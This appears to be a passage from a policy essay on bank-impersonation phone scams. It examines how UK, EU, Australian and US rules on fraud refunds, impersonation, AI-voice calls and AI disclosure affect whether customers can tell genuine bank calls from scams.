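The regulator also notes that firms have rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer took too little care. This is weaker evidence about customers' behaviour than it seems, because it measures banks' decisions. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims on these grounds, while others rejected none. If customers had become more careless but banks had chosen not to challenge them, the figure would be much the same.

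Frontier Economics found that few consumers know about the refund rules, and people can't count on a refund they haven't heard of. This explains why there has been little carelessness so far, but carelessness could increase as more people learn about the rules.

The scams that increased in 2025 also don't fit the objection well, because they were mostly low-value ones, such as payments for goods that never arrived. A customer who loses £80 gets nothing back from a bank that deducts the full £100, so refunds give people the least reason to be careless about small purchases. Criminals may instead have turned to small payments because banks examined large ones more closely.

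In a survey of victims, 85% reported long-term effects from the scam. A refund doesn't undo harms such as lost sleep, and a customer who has been on the phone to a scam agent for an hour isn't calmly weighing the chance of reimbursement.

Banks could test the objection more directly, because they know what share of customers cancel a payment after seeing a specific fraud warning. If that share fell among customers who had learned about the refund rules, but not among similar customers who hadn't, the rules would probably be making people less careful.

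### Refunds pay for payment checks more than for better calls

If the UK rules had led banks to make their calls easier to recognise, that should appear among the measures firms have taken since 2023, which Frontier Economics grouped into categories. To protect their own customers, firms improved payment monitoring, targeted warnings, customer education and tools from outside suppliers. To stop scammers receiving money, they looked for mule accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen funds. Caller verification isn't a listed category, although some may fall under education or outside tools.

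How the rules divide refund costs helps explain this. Before October 2024, a bank that followed the voluntary code generally refunded its own customers, and receiving banks generally paid nothing, so preventing £1 million of refunds saved the customer's bank nearly £1 million. Now the receiving bank pays half, and the same improvement saves the customer's bank only about £500,000. The receiving bank can't make another bank's calls more recognisable, so it spends its money on finding mule accounts. The split has therefore increased the incentive to examine payments, but some of the banks whose names scammers use now have less incentive to make their calls recognisable. In Frontier Economics' data, one firm's yearly refund costs fell by £14 million and another's rose by £18 million.

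Spending the money on payment checks may still be right, since they don't depend on customers noticing anything. But legislators who want real callers to be recognisable will have to require that directly.

The EU text goes some way towards making real callers easier to recognise. Banks must have "robust technical safeguards" against criminals who misuse their communication channels, and the recitals mention the displayed phone number. Telecoms must take measures to detect and prevent impersonation on their networks, but the bank must refund the customer even if a telecom let the spoofed call through. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* explains that online platforms, by contrast, will sometimes have to reimburse banks for fraud that started on their services.

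When a bank suspects that a payment is fraudulent, the text's recitals ask it to make all reasonable efforts to contact the customer before the money leaves. If banks do this by phone, they will make many more of the calls that scammers imitate. The text doesn't require a phone call, so a message in the app should be enough.

The regulation will also let customers cap their payments, and an increase to the cap requested through an app or by phone will take effect after four hours by default. Customers can switch off the delay, but switching it off is subject to the same delay, according to The Portugal Brief. A scam agent that talks someone into raising the limit will have to keep that person convinced for four hours or ring back.

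Australia's framework could do the most to make real callers easier to recognise, because it makes telecoms as well as banks liable for failing to prevent scams. Its effect depends on the details of the sector codes. According to Bright Law's *Scams Prevention Framework draft Codes*, complying with these codes will be the main test of whether a firm took reasonable steps. Banks will build a way of confirming calls if a code requires it, but otherwise a bank that already complies will gain little legal protection from adding one.

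### Laws about the call itself

The US Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, prohibits falsely posing as a business or government agency, or as affiliated with one. Fraud was already illegal, so the rule mainly adds remedies. In 2021 the Supreme Court had blocked the commission's usual route for recovering victims' money through the courts. Under the rule, the commission can seek refunds, plus penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. These remedies are useful when it can find a scammer who has assets in the United States, but the rule doesn't help customers tell whether a call is genuine.

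Rules on automated calls affect banks much more than scammers. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law on automated calls. A bank whose AI agent calls a mobile phone therefore generally needs the customer's prior consent, which must be written if the call is for marketing. Customers can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. The ruling is now less secure because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of this law.

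The FCC's rules also require artificial-voice calls to name the business at the start and give a phone number during or after the message. Banks can make fraud-alert calls without consent if the calls cost the customer nothing and meet other conditions, but these calls must begin with the bank's name and contact details.

This conflicts with the fraud-alert script proposed earlier, which leaves out the phone number so that customers don't learn to ring numbers that a caller reads out. A US bank can comply without teaching that habit if it gives the number printed on its cards and says, "Please check this against your card before you ring." The FCC could solve the problem more simply by letting banks refer customers to the number on the card without reading it out.

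Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This disclosure must come no later than the first interaction, so a bank's voice agent should say that it is an AI in its opening words. The provider, normally the company that developed the agent, must build the disclosure into it. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

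### What an announcement achieves when criminals ignore it

A duty to disclose that a caller is an AI makes legitimate calls more transparent, which is useful apart from any effect on fraud. Customers can decide whether to discuss their debts with software or ask for a person. But criminals can leave out the announcement or copy it.

A missing announcement could still be a warning sign, depending on how many of the bank's genuine calls come from people. In the earlier example, 50 of every 1,000 calls in a bank's name were scams. Suppose AI agents make half of the 950 genuine calls and always announce themselves, while scammers never do. The calls without an announcement would then be 475 genuine calls from staff and 50 scams, so the chance that such a call is a scam would be 9.5%, up from 5%. That is still too low for customers to sensibly hang up because of a missing announcement.

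If AI agents made every genuine outbound call, any caller who didn't disclose being an AI would be a scammer, but this check would stop helping once scammers copied the disclosure. The disclosure may also lead customers to hang up on genuine agents, since many participants in Sharevski and colleagues' study associated artificial voices with scams.

Legislators could make disclosure more useful by requiring each firm to publish, in one place and in a standard format, which numbers it calls from, whether it ever phones about suspicious payments and what its agents never request. Customers could then check calls against this information. Regulators could ring the firm's lines as test customers and penalise any agent, human or AI, that broke the published rules.
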